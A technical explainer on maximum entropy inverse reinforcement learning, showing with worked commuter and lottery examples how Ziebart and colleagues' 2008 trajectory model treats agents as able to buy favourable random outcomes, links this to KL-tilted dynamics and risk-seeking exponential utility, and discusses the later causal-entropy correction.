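# How maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning misreads behaviour when actions have random outcomes

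## What does maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assume about an agent?

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning estimates what an agent wants from a record of what it did. It assumes that the probability of each complete course of events rises exponentially with the reward the agent gets from it. When chance affects the outcome, this amounts to assuming that the agent can choose favourable random outcomes.

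Someone who buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning chooses to buy it but can't control whether it wins. The model, however, treats "buys and wins" and "buys and loses" as separate courses of events, and makes the first more likely the more she values the prize. If she values it enough, the model predicts that she will win nearly every time. Some people do overestimate their influence over random events. *Human irrationality* (2021), a paper on how such biases affect reward estimates, models this "illusion of control" as one of several biases that a person may or may not have, whereas the maximum entropy method assumes that everyone has something close to it.

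*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method, and Ziebart and co-authors published a corrected version, the maximum causal entropy model, in 2010. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores situations, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Often nobody knows how to write that function; a standard example is a robot that has to scramble an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward function from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its use in Google Maps as the largest published one they know of. Engineers there fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

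### Trajectories and features

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and dynamics: the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is a full sequence of states and actions, random outcomes included. If the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour supplies the data) starts in state s₀ and follows π, a trajectory has probability

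P(τ) = π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The demonstrator controls only the π factors, because the environment determines the P factors. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a transition has probability ε, no trajectory through it can have a probability above ε under any policy that an agent could carry out. The lottery winner's trajectory therefore has a probability of at most one in a million.

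Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. For a stretch of road, the features might be its length, its speed limit and whether it ends in a left turn. If θ is the vector of unknown weights and f(τ) is the vector of feature totals along a trajectory τ, the total reward is R(τ) = θ·f(τ).

Linearity makes a useful shortcut possible, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 and which now goes by the name of feature matching. It requires the model to produce the same expected feature totals as the demonstrations:

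Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃

where f̃ is the average over the demonstrated trajectories. Suppose a driver's trips average six miles and two left turns, and that a mile costs her 1 and a left turn 3. Her average reward is −12. Any other policy with the same two averages also gets −12, and it would tie with her just as exactly if a left turn cost 5. An imitator can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without ever learning the weights.

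### Why many rewards and many policies fit

Demonstrations do not uniquely determine the weights. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. A less trivial example starts with a reward that explains the data and assigns an arbitrary number h(s) to each state s. Adding h(s') − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s' changes a route's total reward only by h at its end minus h at its start. All routes between the same two points therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the agent's preferences among them do not change.

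Rawat and Rust show that this causes problems when the dynamics change. A reward that depends only on the state and action has to include the amount added on arrival as an average over next states, calculated under the original dynamics. Under new dynamics, the added amounts no longer cancel, so two rewards that fitted the old data equally well predict different behaviour.

Policies are ambiguous too, because several can match the same average behaviour. For example, three routes to a station might differ only in having zero, one or two left turns, and a demonstrator's trips might average one left turn. Always taking the route with one left turn matches that average, but tossing a coin to choose between the other two also matches it, as does any mixture of these two policies.

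Earlier methods broke the tie by looking for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin. Ziebart and colleagues objected that often no such reward exists, for instance when the demonstrator makes mistakes or the planner's model omits something she cared about.

### The maximum entropy principle

Their own tie-breaker was a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. It rests on Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is:

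H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a certain outcome has 0. Under the principle, the modeller chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet the constraints. For the three routes to the station, "always the middle one" has entropy 0 and the coin toss has 0.69. Equal thirds have 1.10, the maximum, so the modeller chooses them. The usual argument is that any other choice would add a preference the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal defence, that the maximum entropy choice minimises the expected log loss (the penalty for giving low probability to what then happens) when an adversary may pick the true distribution from those that fit the data.

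The exponential falls out of the calculus. To maximise entropy over trajectories, attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ to feature matching and μ to the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

This is the 2008 paper's formula for worlds in which every action has one certain result (Equation 2). Z is the partition function, the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the formula.

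The numbers θ enter the derivation as multipliers for a matching constraint. The derivation involves no decision-making, so interpreting θ as the demonstrator's reward weights is a further step. Under that interpretation, the exponent is the trajectory's total reward R(τ). Trajectories of equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72.

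Suppose the trips in the station example average half a left turn instead of one. The only distribution of the exponential form that matches this average gives the routes with zero, one and two turns probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent, with a weight of −0.83 per turn. On larger problems, an algorithm finds the weights θ that make the demonstrations most probable. At each step it subtracts the model's predicted feature totals from the demonstrated ones and adjusts the weights in the direction of the difference, until the totals match.

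### Choice in proportion to exp(value)

The same exponential was used earlier to model single decisions. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more often. With two actions and β = 1, the agent chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time when that action's value is one unit higher, and 95 per cent of the time when it is three units higher.

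The value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. A ticket with a one-in-five chance of paying 10 is worth 2, and this 2 goes into the exponential. A Boltzmann-rational buyer chooses her action with some randomness, but she values the ticket using the correct odds.

Some noise of this kind is hard to do without, because the optimal policy in a Markov decision process generally picks one action in each state with certainty. A single lapse by the demonstrator would then have probability zero, and no reward could explain it. Rawat and Rust describe how economists derive the same formula by supposing that each action carries a private bonus or cost that the agent sees and the observer does not. If these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, an agent that always does what is best for it looks exactly Boltzmann-rational to the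 observer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) collects several axiomatic arguments for the formula, and points out that an observer can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from the agent's choices. An analyst can therefore fix β at 1 and let the size of the rewards represent how consistent the agent is.

*Human irrationality* calls this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard account of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train language models on people's comparisons between answers. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the model describes a failure to optimise, not how an agent learns or explores.

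### Three routes of equal reward

Boltzmann choice at each junction can give different path probabilities from the 2008 formula over whole trajectories, although the two look similar. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three paths from A to B that all bring the same reward. Two of them leave A together and fork later. Their formula gives each path a probability of one third. If the driver instead chooses at each junction in proportion to exp(Q), where Q is the value of the best way to continue, she has two equally likely options at A and two more at the fork. The separate path then gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. These percentages change when she drives the same roads from B to A.

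The 2008 paper criticises junction-by-junction models for this fault, known as label bias. A path loses probability merely because it runs through a part of the map with many branches, and the path with the highest reward may not be the most probable. The objection is reasonable, but giving each path a third of the traffic also causes a problem. If the two paths that share a start differ by a single block, most people would call them one route, and the formula gives that route two thirds of the traffic. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* makes the general point that exponential choice gives too much probability to near-duplicates.

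### Why the formula is sound when results are certain

A change in how the driver values the shared stretch removes the disagreement. Let r be the reward of each path. In the calculation above, the shared stretch was worth r, the value of its best continuation. Now define the value of a state by a soft maximum over the actions available there:

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

With two continuations worth r each, the shared stretch is worth r + log 2. The exponential of that value is twice the exponential of the separate path's value, so the driver takes the shared stretch with probability 2/3, and each of the three paths has probability 1/3. Choosing turn by turn now gives the same result as choosing a whole trajectory.

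Gleave and Toyer prove that this holds in general when dynamics are deterministic. Without discounting, the argument takes a few lines. The driver chooses with probability π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Because action a leads to exactly one state s', its value is the immediate reward plus the value of that state:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

Multiplying the choice probabilities along a trajectory adds their exponents. Each step contributes r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). The V terms cancel between consecutive steps, and the value after the last step is zero, so the product is exp(R(τ)) / exp(V(s₀)). This is the 2008 formula, with Z equal to exp(V(s₀)).

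In a deterministic world, a list of actions fixes the trajectory, and every P factor on a feasible trajectory equals 1. A trajectory's probability therefore depends only on how the agent tends to choose its actions, which the agent controls.

The problem that first motivated the method fits this description well. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic network of over 300,000 road segments, which is reasonable because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. They had twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, covering about 13,000 trips before they discarded the short and noisy ones. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3 per cent for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The improvement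 over the junction-by-junction model is statistically significant but small.

The proof assumes certain outcomes at one step, where the value of an action is its reward plus the value of the single state it leads to. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) accordingly restrict the plain exponential formula to deterministic environments in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. When an action can lead to several states, a list of actions no longer determines a trajectory. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) notes that the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories may then not factor into a policy and the true dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues also covered this case, and they kept the exponential over whole trajectories.

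## How did the 2008 paper handle random outcomes?

In a 2007 workshop abstract, Ziebart and colleagues described how to fit the reward weights only for problems "where actions have deterministic outcomes". The 2008 paper added random outcomes in a short passage. Equation 3 is the distribution that Ziebart and colleagues wanted but could not compute in general, and Equation 4 is the approximation they used instead. A commuter's choice between two roads shows what goes wrong in each.

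Suppose her main road always takes the same time. The other road crosses a bridge that is open on half of all days, and she can't tell whether it is open until she gets there. Compared with the main road, this route takes 20 minutes less if the bridge is open and 10 minutes more if it is closed. Let the reward be 1 for every ten minutes saved. The main road then has a reward of 0, the open bridge 2 and the closed bridge −1. At the true odds, the bridge saves her five minutes on average.

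### Equation 3: all outcomes drawn in advance

The first formula turns a random world into a collection of deterministic ones. Imagine that before the agent moves, a lottery settles what every action in every state will lead to. Ziebart and colleagues call the resulting list an outcome sample, o. Given o, each action has one certain result, so the exponential formula for deterministic worlds applies to the trajectories that o allows. Equation 3, the outcome-sample model, averages over all the lists:

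P(τ) = Σₒ P(o) · I(τ,o) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(o)

P(o) is the true probability of the list. I(τ,o) is 1 if the trajectory agrees with the list and 0 otherwise. Each list has its own partition function, Z(o), taken over the trajectories that the list allows.

The commuter has two outcome samples, "open" and "closed", each with probability one half. On an open day, her options have weights e⁰ = 1 and e² = 7.39, so Z(open) is 8.39 and she takes the bridge with probability 88 per cent. On a closed day, the weights are 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, so Z(closed) is 1.37 and she takes the bridge with probability 27 per cent. This calculation makes her choice at the junction depend on whether the bridge is open, even though she has not yet seen it.

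The model keeps the lottery's true odds, so the bridge is open on half of all days. But in the model she knows the outcome in advance and chooses the bridge more often when it is open, so she finds it open on 77 per cent of her visits. On a longer journey, she would also know the outcomes at every later junction, including those on roads she never takes, because Z(o) depends on what those roads would have offered.

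Computing Equation 3 is "generally intractable", as Ziebart and colleagues put it, because there are so many outcome samples. Twenty state-action pairs with two possible results each give 2²⁰ samples, just over a million. Each sample needs its own partition function, and each additional pair with two possible results doubles the number of samples.

### From Equation 3 to Equation 4

Two assumptions make the calculation manageable: that "transition randomness has a limited effect on behavior", and that the partition function has the same value for every outcome sample. The algebra relies only on the second assumption, which the first seems meant to justify.

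If every Z(o) equals a common Z, the factor exp(θ·f(τ))/Z no longer depends on o and comes out of the sum. What remains is the total probability of all the lists that agree with τ. That is the chance that each action in τ leads where τ requires, or the product of the transition probabilities. The result is Equation 4, the trajectory model:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The product is correct only if the lottery makes a new draw at each time step. If someone pushes a sticking door twice, each push needs its own draw, because with a single draw a door that stuck once would stick on every later push.

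Dropping the separate partition functions has a larger consequence. In Equation 3, dividing by Z(o) makes the trajectories allowed by each list add up to exactly P(o), so a list full of good luck gets no more probability than it deserves. With a common Z, the trajectories of each list add up to

P(o) · Z(o) / Z

Equation 4 raises the share of lists that offer the agent high rewards, because their Z(o) is large. For the commuter, Z(open) is about six times Z(closed), so the share of open days rises from 50 to 86 per cent. Her choices stay at 88 per cent on open days and 27 per cent on closed days. Equation 4 therefore still treats the agent as knowing the outcomes in advance, as Equation 3 does, but it also changes how likely those outcomes are.

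The predictions differ a good deal, even in this small example. The last column previews the algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues built on Equation 4.

| | Equation 3 | Equation 4 | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 43% | 20% | 20% |
| Bridge, finds it open | 44% | 76% | 40% |
| Bridge, finds it closed | 13% | 4% | 40% |
| Average time saved | 7.5 min | 14.8 min | 4.0 min |

A real commuter can save at most five minutes a day on average, by always taking the bridge. A commuter with a perfect forecast could save ten, by taking it only on days when it is open. Equation 3 predicts a saving between those limits, as expected for an agent who knows the future but chooses with some noise. Equation 4 predicts a saving of 14.8 minutes, which is more than is possible even with a perfect forecast.

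The second assumption, that Z(o) is constant, would hold if the agent could do equally well under every draw of the lottery, because the logarithm of Z(o) is the soft-maximum value of the world that o describes. For the commuter this is true when the weight on time is zero, since both kinds of day then have a partition function of 2. The ratio between the two partition functions is 6 at a weight of 1 and 49 at a weight of 2. The quality of the approximation therefore depends on the weights being estimated, and if the fit starts from zero, the approximation gets worse as the fit proceeds.

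### Algorithm 1

Fitting the weights requires the model's expected feature totals. Computing them by listing every trajectory is impractical. The Pittsburgh road network, for example, offers about three choices at the end of each segment, so there are about 3.5 billion possible paths over just 20 segments. Algorithm 1 avoids listing them by sweeping backwards through the states and then forwards.

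The backward sweep computes a partition function for each state and action. It starts with Z = 1 for every state at the end of the horizon and then repeats two steps:

Z(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · exp(r(s)) · Z(s')

Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Together they add up the numerators of Equation 4 over all continuations without writing any continuation out. An action's probability is then its share of the total:

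π(a|s) = Z(s,a) / Z(s)

Ziebart and colleagues describe this as weighting an action by the expected exponentiated reward of the paths that begin with it. The algorithm exponentiates each path's reward before averaging, and this order matters. For the commuter, the bridge gets a weight of ½ · 7.39 + ½ · 0.37 = 3.88 and the main road gets 1, so she takes the bridge on 80 per cent of days. This agrees with Equation 4.

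The forward sweep finds how often the agent visits each state. It begins with the starting state and pushes probability along, one time step after another:

D(s', t+1) = Σ D(s,t) · π(a|s) · P(s'|s,a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. (The 2008 paper prints this line with two state indices swapped, which would make probability flow backwards along each transition.) Adding up D over time gives the expected visits to each state, and multiplying these by the state's features gives the expected feature totals.

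The P in this line is the true transition probability, so the bridge is open on half of the 80 per cent of days when the commuter heads for it. Under Equation 4, it is open on 95 per cent of those days. To reproduce Equation 4, the forward sweep would have to multiply each transition probability by Z(s') and rescale. Algorithm 1 therefore derives the agent's choices from a model that makes good outcomes more likely than they are, but uses the true probabilities to calculate where those choices lead.

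This affects the learning step. If Equation 4 is the model, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals that Equation 4 predicts. The 2008 paper states that formula, but then computes the predicted totals from the forward sweep's visit counts, treating the two as equal. They are equal in a deterministic world, but when outcomes are random, Algorithm 1 follows a direction that is generally not the gradient of Equation 4's likelihood.

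A commuter who uses the bridge on 80 per cent of days and has average luck there saves four minutes a day, or 0.4 in units of reward. At a weight of 1, Algorithm 1 also predicts 0.4, so it stops. Equation 4 predicts 1.48 at the same weight, so the exact gradient is 0.4 − 1.48 = −1.08, and following it would lower the weight to about 0.12.

Algorithm 1 is better for imitation than the exact method. Feature matching guarantees that an imitator earns as much as the demonstrator, but only if the imitator can achieve the matched totals in the real world. When Algorithm 1 stops, its policy does achieve them. The exact method's policy would achieve them only if good outcomes were more likely than they really are. At a weight of 0.12, the exact method's commuter takes the bridge on 52 per cent of days and really saves 2.6 minutes, compared with the demonstrator's four. Feature matching does not guarantee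 that the inferred weight is correct, because Algorithm 1 still derives the commuter's choices from Equation 4's account of her motives.

A footnote in the 2008 paper deals with luck in the demonstrations. Suppose the commuter crosses on ten days and finds the bridge open on seven. Her recorded average is 11 minutes saved per crossing, though the true average is five. Ziebart and colleagues suggest first fitting the model to the recorded totals, then running the resulting policy in the decision process to get better totals, and repeating. They call this an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard procedure that alternates between filling in uncertain quantities and refitting. The likelihood is not convex, and they omit the derivation for lack of space. The procedure corrects for luck in the data but does not change the backward sweep.

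Teaching texts still include both parts of the method. Osa and colleagues reprint Algorithm 1 in their survey, although they list the treatment of transition probabilities among the method's "main theoretical drawbacks" and refer readers to the causal model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives a version of the trajectory distribution that includes the environment's dynamics.

### The taxi experiment

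The paper's only experiment could not reveal any of these problems because the Pittsburgh road network is deterministic. With only one outcome sample, Z(o) is constant, Equations 3 and 4 both reduce to the deterministic formula, and Algorithm 1's forward sweep gives the exact gradient.

The experiment was a fair success as a test of the deterministic model. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of hard left turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. Besides making a small gain in shared distance, the model's best guess covered at least 90 per cent of the driver's route on 53.0 per cent of test trips, compared with 50.4 per cent for the junction-by-junction model and 43.1 per cent for the fastest route. The gain in probability was more impressive. The average log probability of a driver's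 actual route was −6.85, against −7.91 for the junction-by-junction model, so the new model typically gave the true route almost three times the probability.

To save time, "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared each route only with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives, not with every possible route. This also excluded most circular routes.

In a follow-up paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and the same two co-authors note that many random factors affect the time a driver spends on a stretch of road. They had handled this by including the expected duration in the cost of each road segment and leaving out the variation. The model therefore treated a possible traffic jam as a slightly slower road. This may be good enough for predicting routes, but it means that the model never had to represent a driver taking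 a chance.

### What the authors made of it afterwards

The follow-up calls the 2008 treatment of random outcomes "approximate" and describes its own replacement as exact. Ziebart and colleagues begin with an uncontrolled distribution, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities. Among the distributions that match the features, they then look for the one with the highest entropy relative to the uncontrolled distribution, which is the one that departs from it least.

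Taken literally, that problem leads straight back to Equation 4. If the modeller may choose any distribution over trajectories, the solution is the uncontrolled distribution multiplied by exp(θ·f(τ)) and rescaled. The supposedly approximate formula is the exact answer to the new question. Yet the recursion they print is different:

Z(s) = Σₐ exp( θ·f(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) · Z(s') )

The average over next states is now inside the exponential. The last Z should almost certainly be log Z, because otherwise the recursion doesn't reduce to the ordinary formula when outcomes are certain. The corrected recursion is the same as that of the causal model published the following year. It follows from the same starting point if the modeller can vary the agent's choices but must keep the dynamics fixed, a restriction missing from the follow-up.

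Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) give a clearer diagnosis in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They trace the problem to the conditional random field, a model that predicts one sequence from another. It is typically used for tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence as a noun or a verb. The model can use later words to label earlier ones, which is reasonable because the whole sentence is already there. In the 2008 method, the agent's actions correspond to the labels and the states to the words, so the model lets future states inform present actions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey argue that averaging over the states that have not happened yet does not fix this, because the underlying model stays the same.

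They add that the method lacks the guarantee of the smallest worst-case log loss, which is one of the main arguments for maximum entropy. They also describe its agent as incurring a penalty to override the true odds.

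## In what sense does the model let the agent choose its luck?

The penalty for overriding the true odds becomes visible when the transition probabilities in Equation 4 move into the exponent. Any positive number x equals exp(log x), so the trajectory model is the same as

P(τ) = exp( R(τ) + log P(s₁|s₀,a₀) + log P(s₂|s₁,a₁) + … ) / Z

Each added term is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above 0. A transition of probability p reduces the reward by log(1/p). The formula now looks like the one for a deterministic world in which the agent chooses the outcomes as well as the actions, and loses log(1/p) units of reward for choosing an outcome of probability p.

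The model applies no penalty to a certain outcome, a penalty of 0.69 units of reward to winning a coin toss, and 13.8 to a one-in-a-million chance. For the commuter, one unit of reward is ten minutes, so an open bridge carries a penalty of about seven minutes and saves her 20. Probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so the penalties add up, and winning ten coin tosses in a row carries a penalty of 6.9. But the penalty rises slowly as the odds get longer. It only doubles from one in a thousand to one in a million, so a reward that just offsets the first penalty needs only to double to offset the second.

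In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues call the idea of an agent "paying" for its next state "disconcerting". Gleave and Toyer reach the same interpretation from the deterministic formula. They warn against inserting transition probabilities into it to handle random outcomes, because the agent can then accept a "log cost" to get whichever outcomes give it a better return.

### The value of an action

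The price also affects each single decision. Algorithm 1's backward sweep computes the partition functions Z(s,a) and Z(s). Let Q(s,a) and V(s) be their logarithms, and let the reward depend on the action. The sweep then becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ P(s'|s,a) · exp(V(s'))

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The second line is the soft maximum from the deterministic case. The log term in the first line is a soft maximum too, because each term of its sum equals exp(V(s') − log(1/P(s'|s,a))). It runs over the next states, after subtracting from each state's value the price of getting there. The model therefore handles the environment's random draw with the same operation as the agent's own choice, except that outcomes have prices and actions don't.

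An agent with no control over outcomes would use the average value of the next state, Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s'). Jensen's inequality implies that the log term is never smaller than this average. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of exp(V) is at least the exponential of the average V, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the result. The trajectory model therefore overvalues the gamble unless every possible next state has the same value, in which case the two are equal.

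The log term can't exceed the value of the best possible outcome. It is also at least V(s') − log(1/P(s'|s,a)) for every possible next state s', however bad the other states are, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The model therefore values the commuter's bridge at 2 − 0.69 = 1.31 or more, even if a closed bridge means that she never gets to work. With the actual ten-minute delay, the value is 1.36. Making the closed-bridge outcome worse could lower that value by only about 0.05, whereas the true average would fall without limit.

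The model does not favour uncertainty for its own sake. If an action can lead to a hundred equally good states, the log term equals their common value, as if the outcome were certain. Choosing the policy that maximises the Shannon entropy of whole trajectories introduces a different bias. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the sum of the uncertainty in the actions and in the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results even when they offer no benefit. In Equation 4, the penalties on outcomes cancel that bonus, so only differences in value between outcomes matter.

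### Tilted dynamics

If the agent can pay for outcomes, they no longer occur with their true probabilities. To find the probabilities that Equation 4 implies, add up all trajectories that pass through state s, take action a there and arrive in s'. Their total weight is a product of three factors: one for everything up to and including the action, which is the same for every s'; the true probability P(s'|s,a); and exp(V(s')), the total weight of all the ways to continue from s'. Dividing by the total for all possible next states x gives

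P̃(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) · exp(V(s')) / Σ P(x|s,a) · exp(V(x))

These tilted dynamics multiply the odds of one outcome against another by the exponential of their difference in value. For the commuter, an open bridge is worth 3 more than a closed one, so even odds become 20 to 1, and under Equation 4 she finds the bridge open on 95 per cent of her visits. An impossible outcome stays impossible, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

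The model shifts the odds according to what the agent wants. Suppose a second commuter uses the same bridge on the same mornings but hopes to arrive late, so her weight on time saved is −1. In the trajectory model, she finds the bridge open on only 5 per cent of her visits. If she didn't care about time, the figure would be 50 per cent, which is the true rate.

The tilted dynamics also repair the proof that worked for deterministic worlds. The agent's policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Multiplying it by the tilted probability of the next state gives

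π(a|s) · P̃(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) · exp(r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s))

The V terms cancel between consecutive steps of a trajectory, as before, leaving Equation 4 with Z = exp(V(s₀)). Equation 4 is therefore the exact trajectory distribution for an agent that follows this policy in a world with tilted dynamics.

No policy can make a trajectory more probable than the product of its transition probabilities. The trajectory model exceeds that limit whenever exp(R(τ)) is larger than Z, or equivalently whenever R(τ) is larger than V(s₀), and no real agent could then produce the model's distribution over trajectories. This never happens in a deterministic world, because exp(R(τ)) is one of the terms summed in Z. When outcomes are random, that term is multiplied by the transition probabilities, which may make it very small.

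For the commuter, V(s₀) is 1.58 and the open bridge brings a reward of 2. Equation 4 therefore gives that trajectory a probability of 76 per cent, though the bridge is open on only half of days. The lottery is a more extreme case. If a free ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20 units of reward, the model predicts that the agent will take the ticket and win with a probability of 99.6 per cent. Gleave and Toyer note that rescaling the probabilities to sum to one does not prevent this.

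### How much luck the agent buys

The price log(1/p) buys an outcome for certain, but the tilted dynamics only shift the odds. The price of a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P'‖P) = Σ P'(x) · log( P'(x) / P(x) )

The divergence is zero when P' and P are identical, and it grows as P' gives more probability to outcomes that are rare under P. If an outcome has probability p under P and P' makes it certain, the divergence is log(1/p), the same penalty as before.

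A result known as the Donsker–Varadhan or Gibbs variational formula connects this price to the log term in the recursion:

log Σ P(s') · exp(V(s')) = max over P' of [ Σ P'(s') · V(s') − KL(P'‖P) ]

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) gives the formula in this form, and *InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning seasonal energy storage, states that the exponential tilt attains the maximum. The proof is short. Substituting the definition of the tilted dynamics P̃ into KL(P'‖P̃) and rearranging gives, for any P',

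Σ P'(s') · V(s') − KL(P'‖P) = log Σ P(s') · exp(V(s')) − KL(P'‖P̃)

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The left side is therefore largest when P' equals P̃, where it equals the log term.

This gives "choosing luck" an exact meaning. The trajectory model assigns an action the value it would have if the agent could replace the true odds with any others and chose those that maximised average reward minus the divergence. For the commuter, the best choice raises the chance of an open bridge from 50 to 95 per cent. Her average reward on the bridge is then 1.86, and subtracting the divergence of 0.50 leaves 1.36. Making the bridge certain to be open would increase the divergence to 0.69 and leave slightly less, 1.31.

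Small shifts in probability carry very small penalties. Raising the chance of an open bridge from 50 to 55 per cent gains the commuter 0.15, with a penalty of 0.005. For small shifts, the gain grows in proportion to the shift but the penalty grows with its square, so some shift is always worthwhile if the outcomes differ in value.

The model also gives the agent only a small penalty for avoiding rare disasters. The penalty for ruling out an outcome of probability q is log(1/(1−q)), which is about 0.01 for a 1 per cent risk, however terrible the outcome. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the model favours risky actions because an agent with even a little influence over the dynamics would sensibly use it to remove the unlikely but extremely bad results of those actions.

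The divergence penalties add up over time. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) uses the rule that the divergence between two random processes over many steps is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, averaged over the states the replacement process visits. V(s₀) is therefore the highest score an agent can get by choosing both a policy and a set of replacement dynamics, where the score is the expected total of the rewards plus the entropy of its action choices minus the divergences.

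*A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward* (2015) proves a similar theorem for processes that run forever. Its agent maximises the growth rate of the expected exponential of its total reward. The maximum rate equals the highest average of reward minus divergence that the agent could reach if it also chose the transition probabilities, where the divergence is between the chosen probabilities and the true ones.

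Reversing the sign of the values turns the benefactor into an opponent, who makes outcomes worse for the agent and incurs the same penalty for changing them. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* uses this reversal to derive a worst-case objective for training policies that have to work when the dynamics are uncertain. In that setting the tilt makes an agent cautious, because it moves probability towards the cases in which the policy does badly.

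### A taste for gambles

In economics, the log term is the certainty equivalent of a gamble for someone with an exponential utility function. A utility function u assigns a worth to each amount, and the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure amount with the same expected utility, u⁻¹(E[u(X)]). If u(x) = exp(x), this is log E[exp(X)]. The exponential curves upwards, so each extra unit of reward is worth more than the one before, and a chance of a large win outweighs an equal chance of an equally large loss. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains that a utility function of this shape makes an agent risk-seeking, so its certainty equivalent for a gamble is higher than the gamble's average reward.

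The criterion is older than inverse reinforcement learning. Howard and Matheson introduced it for Markov decision processes in 1972, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They maximised the certainty equivalent of the total reward, by working backwards from the end when the process had a fixed length. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, write the criterion as

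−(1/γ) · log E[ exp(−γ · total reward) ]

where a positive γ describes an agent that avoids risk and a negative γ one that likes it. The trajectory model corresponds to γ = −1, which for small gambles adds about half the variance of the reward to its average.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 with a sure 50. Both average 50, and most people take the sure 50. If 100 counts as one unit of reward, the trajectory model values the lottery the same as a sure 700.

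The exponential has a practical advantage that helps to explain why it turns up in both fields. Adding a sure amount r to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly r:

log E[exp(r + V)] = r + log E[exp(V)]

The immediate reward therefore comes out of the logarithm, and a backward sweep can handle one step at a time without tracking how much the agent has already earned. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that no other risk-sensitive utility function has this constant attitude to risk.

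The simple form no longer holds when rewards are discounted. Because each step's reward counts for less than the last, the same gamble has smaller stakes later on, and the agent's effective appetite for risk shrinks with time. Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy may then change from step to step even though the environment stays the same. Simply putting a discount factor in front of the log term gives a different criterion, which applies the risk attitude again at every step.

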